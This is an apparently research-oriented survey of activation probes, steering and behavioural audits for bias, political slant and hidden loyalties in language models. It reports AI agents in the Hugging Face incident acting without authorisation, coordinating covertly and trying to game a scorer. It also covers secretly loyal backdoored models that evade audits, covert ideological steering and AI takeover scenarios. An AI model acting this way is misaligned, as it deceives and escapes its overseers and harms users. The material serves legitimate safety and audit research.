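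Other comparisons suggest that the amount of training data matters a great deal. According to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), asking a model is a reasonable baseline when computation isn't scarce, but probes can do substantially better with enough training data. The paper recommends combining the two by putting a question about the text in the prompt and then probing the activations. In *AxBench*, a benchmark on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, simple methods based on activations were best for detecting concepts, but prompting was best for steering.

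The seven tasks mainly monitor hallucination and toxicity, along with harmful requests and untruthfulness. None measures ideology, manipulation or moral reasoning. Annotators can often label the monitored harms from the text and a source of facts, but they may disagree about what manipulation is.

The texts also came from existing datasets, so the monitors mostly detected properties of text the model was given. Good results on this task support using activations to screen text with little compute, but they don't show that activations can predict how the model will behave on its next prompt. The main comparisons test monitors and judges separately, so they can't show how many additional cases an overseer would catch by using both.

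UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the method also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. This is encouraging for overseers outside the English-speaking world, but the announcement gives no error rates by language, so they can't tell from it whether an alarm threshold set in one language would work in another.

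### Bias that direct questions miss

Behavioural tests can miss a bias if the questions are too direct. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B using two kinds of prompt. In an explicit prompt, the model had to rate its agreement that "black" is related to "revolver". In an implicit prompt, it had to match the words "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver". Other prompts used words for guilt or negative traits.

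An unbiased model should almost never agree with the explicit statements. On the implicit prompts, it should link "black" with the negative word about half the time.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answers to explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| "Black" linked with the negative word on implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An auditor who used only explicit prompts would have concluded that alignment training removed most of the bias. But the implicit prompts are also behavioural tests, so finding the contrast did not require access to activations. Sun and colleagues used activations to look for an explanation of the contrast.

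They took activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and transplanted them into a question asking whether a word referred to race or colour. They did this in the 8B models and calculated a "race blind" score:

score = change in probability of "color" − change in probability of "race"

On the ambiguous words "black" and "white", the aligned model scored 0.188 and the base model scored −0.022. The aligned model's score was almost the same when the prompt explicitly mentioned colour (0.189). It scored −0.345 for names such as DeShawn and Jake, so it could represent race when the context was clear. Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model represents the ambiguous words as colours, so its safeguards against racial bias don't activate. When they replaced the activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

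But if the model treats "black" as a colour, the 91.4% may partly measure what English speakers associate with that colour. Revolvers are often black, and English uses the word in many negative expressions. When the implicit prompts used names instead, the 70B model made biased matches 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from an unbiased model. The label "implicit bias" therefore needs the same scrutiny as the name of a probe, because the experiment is good evidence that alignment changed how the model handles ambiguous words, but weaker evidence that the aligned model is more biased against Black people.

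### What a model infers about its user

Asking a model what it assumes about a user can also be misleading. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied these assumptions in 14,000 simulated conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated users asked for advice over six rounds, often about a stereotypical interest. One man, for example, asked about clothing design. Some users first stated their age, gender, race or socio-economic status.

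The researchers trained probes on the introductions and applied them later in each conversation. They also had the users ask direct questions such as "What is my race?" and indirect ones, such as a request for books about people from their background.

All three models retained what users had said about themselves, though some avoided stating it when asked. When users had given no such information, all three inferred it from stereotypes, especially for gender and race. Stereotypical interests could even lead the models to assume a gender other than the one a user had stated. An auditor who relied only on direct questions could therefore miss some of these inferences.

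The probes could also mislead an auditor by understating how much information the model had retained about a user. By the end of conversations in which users had stated their age, OLMo's probe identified the right age group only 67% of the time. Yet in about 90% of conversations, OLMo still assigned the highest probability to the correct age group when completing the sentence "I think the age of this user is".

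The researchers also added that unfinished sentence before taking the probe readings, so the readings may partly reflect what the model can predict when prompted, which it had not necessarily computed beforehand.

Inferring a user's gender does harm only if it affects the model's answers. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that small cues, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or using the slang "no cap", changed models' recommendations. The shift a cue caused in a model's activations tracked the change in its recommendations. Removing that shift reduced the cue's effect at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping.

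However, an auditor has to run the prompt with and without the cue to measure the change in activations. The same two runs can also produce recommendations, which the auditor can compare directly. The internal measure would add more if it also predicted changes in recommendations on prompts that nobody had tested in both versions.

### Finding and reducing bias in hiring

Bias in hiring decisions is easier to connect to a harm. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

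In simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. When given details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The biases consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

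Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' reasoning did not show that demographic signals were affecting their decisions. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its explanations.

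Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They found directions for race and gender from made-up scenarios, and moved every reading along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the activations, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. If the average reading is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, every reading becomes 2. Ordinary ablation would set every reading to 0, and in early trials this left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

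The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked on CVs that signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network, although the directions came from other kinds of text. Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

These results are good evidence that the models use information along these directions when they make biased decisions. But more realistic prompts revealed the bias. The simple and realistic prompts both contained signs of race, so a probe could probably have detected race in both, even though the decisions were clearly biased only with the realistic ones.

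In the two studies of racial bias, Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing information about race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding some. An auditor therefore can't treat a low reading for race as a sign of low bias without checking the model's behaviour on the same task.

### The case for relying on behaviour

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that overseers should spend their money on better prompts. An unfair rejection harms an applicant whatever happened inside the model, and overseers can compare decisions without a theory of activations. Behavioural tests have also revealed bias in commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read. And in the experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, access to activations didn't improve predictions of behaviour.

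The difficulty is that someone has to think of the right prompts and run enough of them. Suppose about half of all applicants get an interview, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d at the usual 5% significance level. Without matched CVs, the number of applicants needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (2.8/d)²

Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points takes about 390 applicants per group, but detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 9,800. Using matched CVs reduces these numbers. Computers can easily count yes-or-no decisions, but people would struggle to judge thousands of long answers for subtle condescension.

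| | Behavioural test | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Untested prompts | A clean result may not carry over to realistic conditions | A direction may carry over, but the auditor still has to check it |
| Wording | A new line in the prompt can create or remove a bias | A change of layout can change the reading |
| Models that recognise a test | The model may behave well only during the test | The reading may reveal a hidden tendency, or may change during the test too |
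| Access | The auditor only needs to send prompts | The auditor needs the weights or the developer's help |
| Cost | Rises with the number of prompts and the length of the answers | Low for each text, after the cost of labels and validation |
| Checks by outsiders | Anyone with access to the model can repeat the prompts and read the answers | An outsider also needs the exact probe, layer and model version |

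The clearest advantage of internal readings is that they need little time, computing power and data. UC San Diego reports that Beaglehole's team could find a concept and steer a model towards it in under a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples. These figures don't include the work of defining a contested construct and checking its labels. The team also couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

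Showing that probes have wider coverage requires testing them on texts unlike their training data. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* trained probes on synthetic conversations, after removing those that a classifier could easily identify from words such as "emergency". It then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts and discussions of mental health. Probes for manipulation would need a similar test.

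The argument about models that recognise a test is harder to assess, because none of the bias experiments examined it. Internal readings would help if a harmful tendency left a trace in the activations while the model was behaving well. Researchers could test this by training a model to discriminate only when it believes an application is real, then checking whether a probe can identify that model from its activations on prompts that are obviously tests. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for hidden triggers, but its task was easier because the trigger had already switched on the harmful behaviour it detected.

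### Letting each method choose the next test

An auditor can use behavioural tests to decide what to look for inside a model, then use the internal results to choose new behavioural tests. This would probably help most with CVs that contain no names, because hints about race may be scattered through an applicant's hobbies, schools and writing style, which are harder to swap than a name.

For an open hiring model, the procedure could work like this:

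1. Run matched CVs with different names under simple and realistic prompts, and record where the decisions differ.
2. Edit the race reading to the midpoint in those cases. If the difference disappears, keep the direction. If it doesn't, look for other directions.
3. Apply the same edit to a large collection of real CVs without names. Rank the CVs by how much the edit changes the model's probability of answering "yes".
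4. For the CVs at the top of the ranking, have people write matched versions without the suspected hints, and compare the unedited model's decisions. Do the same for CVs chosen by an experienced tester and for a random sample.
5. If the model treats a low-ranked CV unfairly, return to step 2 to find out what the direction missed.

The fourth step also gives an estimate of added value. Suppose the auditor tests 100 CVs from each source and finds unfair differences in 12 of those chosen by the internal ranking, 5 of those chosen by the tester and 3 of the random ones. The ranking looks much better than the tester, but the standard error of the difference is:

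√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.039

The difference of 0.07 is about 1.8 standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. If the same rates held for 300 CVs from each source, the difference would be about 3.1 standard errors. The auditor should also check how many of the unfair decisions the tester would have found anyway, and what the tester could have found with the money spent on the internal analysis.

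## Covert steering with located directions

Karvonen and Marks reduced racial bias in language models' hiring decisions by moving the models' internal reading of each applicant's race to the midpoint between two groups. Someone could use the same directions to favour one group by moving the readings away from the midpoint. Similarly, an overseer can monitor a direction for political ideology for signs of slant, but an operator can also push the model along it to create slant.

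An operator steers a model with the same probe weights that an overseer uses to measure its stance. But a direction that measures a stance accurately may still control it poorly, as with the late heads in Llama 2.

### Pushing a model towards one party

In *The Amplifying Mirror* (June 2026), Tam trained a probe for political party on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 190,491 congressional tweets as the study of alignment training. The probe separated the parties' tweets with an AUROC of 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets it had not seen.

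Tam then gave the model 150 prompts on contested issues and pushed its activations towards one party or the other, or removed the partisan direction. The table summarises five of the results.

| Subject of the prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All | Full insurance for every American | "a nightmare for taxpayers" | "a step back for patient care" |
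| A $15 minimum wage | A study finding gains for 41 million workers | A study finding a cost of $1,200 per family | Benefits for workers, but possible job losses |
| Repealing Obamacare | A "reckless" move | Higher costs for people who are already ill | A public health crisis |
| Adding Supreme Court justices | A "grave threat" to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though constitutional | A disaster for democracy |
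| Bernie Sanders | A champion of the working class | The radical left | A plain biography |

The first two prompts show the clearest reversals of stance. On the Sanders prompt, the model changed its tone and vocabulary to those of one political camp. On Obamacare, it opposed repeal when steered in either direction and changed only whom it cited. On the Supreme Court, steering left produced an argument against adding justices, although mostly Democrats have proposed adding them. Tam calls the changes "systematic and predictable", which overstates their consistency in these examples, and doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts showed each kind of change.

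The model also invented quotations from real public figures. It quoted Barack Obama condemning the Supreme Court plan at a fundraiser when steered left, and Representative Mo Brooks predicting a tax increase of 20–30% when steered right. Tam could not trace either statement to the person named. Such quotations could make slanted text more convincing because the speakers are real and usually belong to the political side the text favors.

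But the model also invented a newspaper byline for a real commentator after Tam removed the partisan direction. Disturbing the activations in any direction may be enough to make this model invent sources. Testing equally large changes in random directions would show how much of the invention is due to partisanship.

Steering also changed answers to some questions with no obvious political content. Asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Someone planning a move would have little reason to suspect political slant in a list of cities. Advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan change.

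### Why removing the direction did not produce neutral text

Removing the direction worked for Sanders and roughly for the minimum wage, but the text on Medicare for All still sounded conservative and the text on Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread through the model's weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild what was removed.

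The way a probe chooses its weights could be a fourth. In the earlier example with two activations, the first was ideology plus formality, the second was formality alone, and the ideal probe had the weights (1, −1). Ablating that direction leaves both activations with the same value:

x₁′ = x₂′ = ideology/2 + formality

The probe's score is now always 0, but both activations contain half of the ideology, including the one that had none before. An auditor who checked only the score would think the ideology had been completely removed.

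One of Tam's results fits this explanation. A direction based on the difference between the parties' average activations had an AUROC of 0.715, far below the trained probe's. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions. The gap would also appear if the probe used some of its weights to cancel out variation unrelated to party. In either case, an operator can't claim that a model is neutral just because they removed a partisan direction.

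### Why users would not notice

Hidden instructions are text, so employees can leak them and researchers can sometimes reconstruct them from a model's answers (Kröger and Barkett, 2025, *Don't Change My View*). Steering changes the numbers the model computes after it receives the text, so a company could publish its complete instructions and still slant the answers. Zhang steered an image generator along a political direction learned from text, and reports that the people and style in its pictures changed though the prompt stayed the same.

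Users would see only the answers, and they would usually have to compare answers to matching questions to notice a slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses the term "covert political bias" for inconsistent treatment of the two sides, such as adding caveats to only one side's arguments.

Even a slant that researchers can measure may be far too small for a user to see. For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers had 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a vote outright. These results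 are preliminary, and nobody at OpenAI need have intended the effect. But someone who compared two separate groups of answers would need roughly this many in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size:

n ≈ 2 × (2.8/0.10)² ≈ 1,570

### Cheaper ways to slant a model

An operator who wants slanted answers can also write a hidden instruction or fine-tune the model on slanted examples.

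| | Hidden instruction | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes | A few sentences | Example texts, computing time and permission to retrain the model | The model's weights, labelled texts and control of the software that runs it |
| Different slants for different users | Easy | Requires several versions of the model | Easy |
| What could expose it, besides the answers | Leaked or reconstructed text | Training records, or a comparison of weights | Records or inspection of the running software |

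The instruction is enough for most purposes, as the tests of political personas and the voter experiment showed. Aldahoul and colleagues, who ran the voter experiment, add that a small effect could grow as people return to the same assistant, which a single-session experiment can't measure.

Steering takes more computing, though not enough to stop a company. Tam's whole analysis took over 50 hours on a graphics processor, much of which went to work that steering doesn't require. Other researchers are extending the technique. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifting models' ideology in several languages without fully retraining them, and *IDEEA* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the steering to each input and also works on political leaning.

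Published directions probably add little risk. Each one fits a particular version of a particular model, so a direction for Llama is useless to someone who wants to slant ChatGPT. A developer with bad intentions can compute its own from public data such as Tam's tweets. Steering is easier to conceal than prompting, because there is no instruction to leak. The general finding that ideology can be steered may be more useful to a manipulator than any published direction, and it is already widely known.

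The evidence for persuasion is much weaker, because Jaipersaud and colleagues' probe for persuasion success may mostly detect agreement. Steering a model along the probe's direction might make it write as if it had already persuaded someone, without making it more persuasive. A direction taken from a model while it was persuading people would be more concerning.

### How xAI changed Grok

The best-documented covert changes to a chatbot's politics were made with ordinary instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up the baseless claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change that instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). In February, the company had also blamed its staff for instructions to censor criticism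 of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who owns xAI. Users learned of the May change from Grok's strange answers before the company explained it.

The changes in July came from the company itself. Fortune (2025) reported that new instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk complained and promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer then changed to low fertility rates.

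The New York Times measured the shift by giving Grok 41 political questions under the different instructions xAI had used over time. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025), so the instructions gave only rough control. They also backfired when Grok, after being told to be "politically incorrect", praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI temporarily withdrew that instruction, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

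By July, xAI had promised to publish Grok's instructions, so these changes were less hidden than the one in May, though users would have had to look up the instructions to see them. If xAI had steered Grok's activations instead, the published instructions wouldn't have revealed it. No company is publicly known to have slanted a chatbot by steering activations, but this is weak evidence that none has, because outsiders can't inspect the software that runs most commercial models.

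### Who could misuse a direction

Developers have the most opportunity to steer a model covertly, because they control the weights and the running software, and their products reach the most people. The May incident suggests that one employee may be able to do it alone.

Deployers are companies that build products on someone else's model. If the model is closed, they can usually only write instructions for it, but if it is open, they can also steer or retrain it without telling anyone.

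Private users of open weights have the same technical freedom but no audience that already trusts their chatbot. They are more likely to post slanted text under invented names, or to share an altered model that other people install. Safeguards aimed at companies would do little to prevent either.

### Disclosure

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering as possible deception of consumers. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) describes the proposal as covering developers who deliberately configure a system to pursue goals other than accuracy. This seems to include altering a model's activations as well as writing hidden instructions. Disclosure buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The FTC (2026) accepted comments until 31 July.

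The definition's main drawback is its breadth. It also covers avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal risk, and the FTC argues that complying with Colorado's law on discriminatory AI could mislead consumers unless companies disclose it. If almost every chatbot needed a warning, users would soon ignore it, and it wouldn't help them tell a cautious company from a manipulative one.

The proposal also gives the government a say in what counts as slanted. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026), an opinion article in The New Republic, points out that the Trump administration, which has attacked AI companies as "woke", would currently decide what "ideological" means. A narrower rule could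 require companies to disclose any deliberate change to how a chatbot treats parties, candidates or ballot issues, without asking officials to judge which answers are true.

### Independent tests of the deployed system

If a company steers its chatbot covertly, outsiders need a way to detect the change. Kröger and Barkett tested a method that uses only the chatbot's answers. An auditor asks the same questions at two times, converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compares the averages of the two batches. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the batches many times. If the real batches differ more than almost all the shuffled ones, something has probably changed.

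The method was right in 95% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and topic. It worked even when the altered instructions told a model to let a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning it. For Grok 4, the researchers wrote one conservative Christian version of the real system prompt, and the method classified all 50 trials correctly. Because the method needs no access to the model's internals, it could in principle also detect steering, but the researchers tested it only on changes to system prompts.

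The method detects any change, including harmless ones. Earlier work found that even a typing error in the instructions can set it off. Regular use also produces false alarms. An auditor who checked 10 topics every week at the usual 5% threshold would expect this many a year from a chatbot that never changed:

10 × 52 × 0.05 = 26

If a company had slanted its chatbot from the first day, there would be no change to detect, but comparing it with rival products can still reveal a slant. In a Washington Post test described in Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in about 80% of its responses, while Gemini gave both sides in about 93%. Such a comparison can't show whether anyone introduced the slant on purpose.

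Auditors also have to test the product that people use. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers to the Times's questions were much more neutral in a version for businesses, which ran without the public version's instructions. CITP Blog criticises audits that query models through code for a similar reason. Testing real accounts is slower and more expensive, and participants have to let researchers use accounts that may contain private conversations.

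### Controls on changes, and selective publication

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for problems around the clock. Someone had got around its existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. To guard against covert steering, a company would also have to log every change to the weights and to the software that runs them. An outside auditor could then match a suspicious shift in the model's answers to a recorded change.

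Reviews slow urgent repairs, such as withdrawing the instruction that led Grok to praise Hitler. A company could let engineers restore an earlier approved version immediately and require approval only for new versions. Outside access to the logs could expose trade secrets. An internal review also offers little protection when the owner wants the change, as in July.

Researchers can also limit what they publish. *Genesis Steering* (2026) studies directions that can weaken a model's refusals. It withholds the model's responses to harmful prompts, apart from the first sentence of a few examples. It also notes that the directions are simple differences of means, which other researchers already know to work. Leaving out harmful text does little to hinder research, but withholding the directions would prevent others from checking whether a "partisan" direction responds to politics or to formatting.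 It also wouldn't stop a capable manipulator, who could compute a replacement. The case for withholding is stronger when a direction has been shown to make a widely used open model better at changing people's minds.

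## Catastrophic risk or present-day fairness

A probe that exposed a secretly biased chatbot would protect the people who rely on its answers. It is less clear whether such a probe could help prevent a catastrophe, such as AI agents breaking into critical computer systems or a small group using AI to seize power.

One view, which might be called the fairness view, is that measuring ideology, persuasion and moral values inside a model mainly serves fairness, consumer protection and political neutrality, while severe risks depend on whether the model deceives its overseers, recognises a test or acts without authorisation. People seldom argue for this view outright, but it fits what investigators of serious incidents ask about, namely agents' instructions, reasoning, collaboration and concealment.

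What might be called the power view holds that some of the worst risks are themselves social, including mass manipulation, hidden loyalty to a person or faction, and help in seizing power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, urges technical researchers to make hidden loyalties a priority. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that hidden loyalties to the leaders of institutions are a key risk factor for AI-enabled coups. However, a probe for ideology would not necessarily detect a model with a hidden loyalty.

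### Which readings would have helped at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. While looking for ways around impossible tasks, some agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Cotra, who works for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

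The agents had already worked out how to compute their flags. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, a check OpenAI had not set up. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described it as an attempt to steal solutions. The break-in fits both explanations, so an overseer would need evidence about motives to choose between them.

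The table compares six concepts that a probe might have tried to read.

| Concept | What the investigators found | Value to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without authorisation | Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task | High |
| Deceiving an automated scorer | At least 20% of agents showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions | High, if the label covers deceiving software |
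| Deceiving people | Agents rarely wrote about this, though some gave malicious files innocent descriptions | Low as an early warning |
| Group loyalty and peer pressure | Agents pressed others to risk their own tasks for the group | Could help explain how the activity spread |
| Moral values | Agents used moral arguments for and against taking part | Low without knowing what the values supported |
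| Political ideology | None of the seven kinds of motive in the analysis was political | None |

Readings of moral values could have misled an overseer. One agent hesitated to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its own task but help the others cheat, then reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". A high fairness reading might have reassured an overseer, even though the agent was using fairness as a reason to help with cheating. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering, while the group continued to use a computer it had hacked. An overseer therefore needs to know which decision a value affects.

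A label for deception could also have been too narrow. A probe trained only on lies to people might have missed much of the scheming against the scorer. Manipulation has the same definition problem, though deception sounds more technical.

The fairness view is therefore largely right about this attack, but group loyalty and peer pressure are social constructs too. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A probe for this kind of conformity might have helped an overseer find agents likely to follow others into an attack.

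An overseer could have learned most of this without reading activations, because the agents wrote out their reasoning. The advantage of probes would have been their lower cost. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse them with AI agents. The AI agents doing the analysis often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and in one case failed to make clear that the agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A cheap probe could have helped people decide which transcripts to read first.

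Even a weak monitor would have had many chances to notice the activity. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours. If a monitor had a 10% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, its chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The true figure would be lower because most of the agents were copies of the same model, so the monitor would tend to miss them for the same reasons.

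Monitoring a vector like the "desperate" one in Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have given an earlier warning, since that vector became active when the model repeatedly failed tests. Outside researchers can't easily check whether it would have for the main model in the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated that model.

### Building a model with a hidden loyalty

A hidden loyalty can be much harder to notice because it may affect very few conversations. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that someone has intentionally made to advance the interests of a particular actor (the principal) without disclosing this. The principal could be a politician, a company executive or a state. Some of these models would act on the loyalty only after a password or other narrow trigger, while others would look for opportunities in every conversation.

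In the best-known case in a deployed model, users found in July 2025 that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The behaviour resembled a loyalty, but xAI called it unintended. If so, nobody planted it, and the case may not meet the definition.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to be secretly loyal to one person, the principal. The models were meant to encourage extreme action, including violence, when a user showed extreme views that would help the principal if acted on, and to behave normally otherwise. A post about the experiment, with the same title, names the principal as Emmanuel Macron and shows the model refusing a similar request about Giorgia Meloni.

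The models encouraged extreme action in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. They almost never did so for another politician or when the user's views didn't meet the conditions. Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could discover the loyalty through prompts alone. The table gives the results of five techniques with fixed prompts, such as asking the model directly or starting its answer for it.

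| What the auditor knew | Detection rate in the three main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that trigger this loyalty | 0% |
| The principal, but not the conditions | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and model |

Each rate comes from only 30 responses, so a technique with a measured rate of zero could have a true rate of up to about 10%. The models also became less reliable in conversations unlike those in their training data. A better-funded attacker might fix that, so the experiment doesn't show how a mature loyalty would behave.

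Checking the training data worked better. In one mixture, 12.5% of the examples were designed to create the loyalty. A language model gave its highest concern rating to 7 of 100 sampled conversations, and 5 of those 7 came from the harmful examples. When the harmful share fell to about 3%, only 1 of the 3 conversations with the highest rating was harmful, but one could be enough to start an investigation. Other research suggests that attackers can hide an influence in data that looks harmless.

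### Why an ideology probe would probably miss it

An ideology probe is designed to detect a political position, while these models favour one person. Someone could also plant a loyalty to a company or a foreign state without changing the model's positions on tax or abortion. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists ideology as a possible motive for insiders who tamper with a model, but an insider's politics need not appear in the model's answers.

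One variant, a 7B model that Lamerton and Roger trained without any examples of when to refuse, suggests an exception. It encouraged extreme action for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations, though they think the true number may be closer to 13 after allowing for grading errors. The mistakes were concentrated among politicians whose politics were similar to the principal's. An ideology probe might help detect a crude loyalty like this one, which extends to a whole political camp. Training on refusals made the loyalty specific to one person and removed most of that clue.

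A probe also needs to read the model at the right moment. If the trigger occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in n randomly chosen conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 500 conversations has only about a 5% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000. In conversations without the trigger, a reading of the model's ideology could look the same as one from a model without the loyalty.

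A persuasion monitor that runs on every conversation would at least be running when the trigger occurred. It might then flag the model's encouragement of violence, as an ordinary text monitor for incitement could. But neither monitor would reveal who the principal is. To find out, the overseer would have to replace the politician's name and check whether the model's behaviour changed.

Searching systematically is expensive. With 200 possible principals, 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need:

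200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 conversations

Persuasion probes are better suited to mass manipulation, which must affect many people to succeed, so a monitor has many chances to detect it. A model that pushes a small fraction of users towards one candidate may still be hard to distinguish from one that writes campaign speeches on request.

### Looking for loyalty itself

Internal readings could reduce the effort of the search if a loyalty left traces even when its trigger was absent. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) starts from the premise that a model must represent a secret internally to act on it, which leaves open whether the model represents the secret at other times. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that narrow triggers may leave little to detect, and that a probe meant to detect loyalty to someone could instead detect ordinary knowledge about them. Probes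 for voting scores already have a similar problem, because they respond to politicians' names.

2vane claims that *LoyalLens*, a project from a short research sprint, overcame the problem of rare triggers in small models. 2vane trained a loyal model and a control on data that differed only by about 120 tokens in the answers. A probe distinguished the two models' activations with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that didn't mention the principal.

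The matched training data makes it likely that those tokens caused the difference. But the probe may only distinguish between the two models, without measuring anything that would identify loyalty in a third. The direction did not transfer to other principals, and an auditor would rarely have a matched clean version of a suspicious model. 2vane also found that the loyal models generally favoured the principal but didn't favour it more when more was at stake, which is a simpler tendency than a plan to advance someone's interests.

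Results from a broader benchmark, Anthropic's *AuditBench*, are less encouraging. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which an AI auditor tried to identify using different sets of tools. Tools that generated varied prompts worked best overall, while tools for reading the model's internals helped mainly with easier targets. Some tools produced accurate evidence that the auditor failed to use.

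### Seizing power without political text

An ideology probe may have almost nothing to detect in the most extreme loyalty scenarios. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* attributes one such scenario to Davidson. In it, secretly loyal systems take over AI research, tamper with training so that their successors have the same loyalty, and eventually seize power for their principal.

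Much of this work would be code and training data. A model could add a harmful example to a dataset without writing anything political, and a probe for partisanship might correctly score the code as neutral. Signs of concealment or unauthorised access would be more useful at that stage, as the fairness view predicts.

The power view still identifies whom a model is serving, which those signs would not show. A model that secretly helps a president and one that secretly helps itself might both alter the same file, but overseers would need to respond differently. Stopping the model may be enough if it is helping itself, but a president may have people inside the company who can try again. Overseers therefore need this information, which neither a general deception probe nor a left-right score is designed to provide.

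### How far deception probes have come

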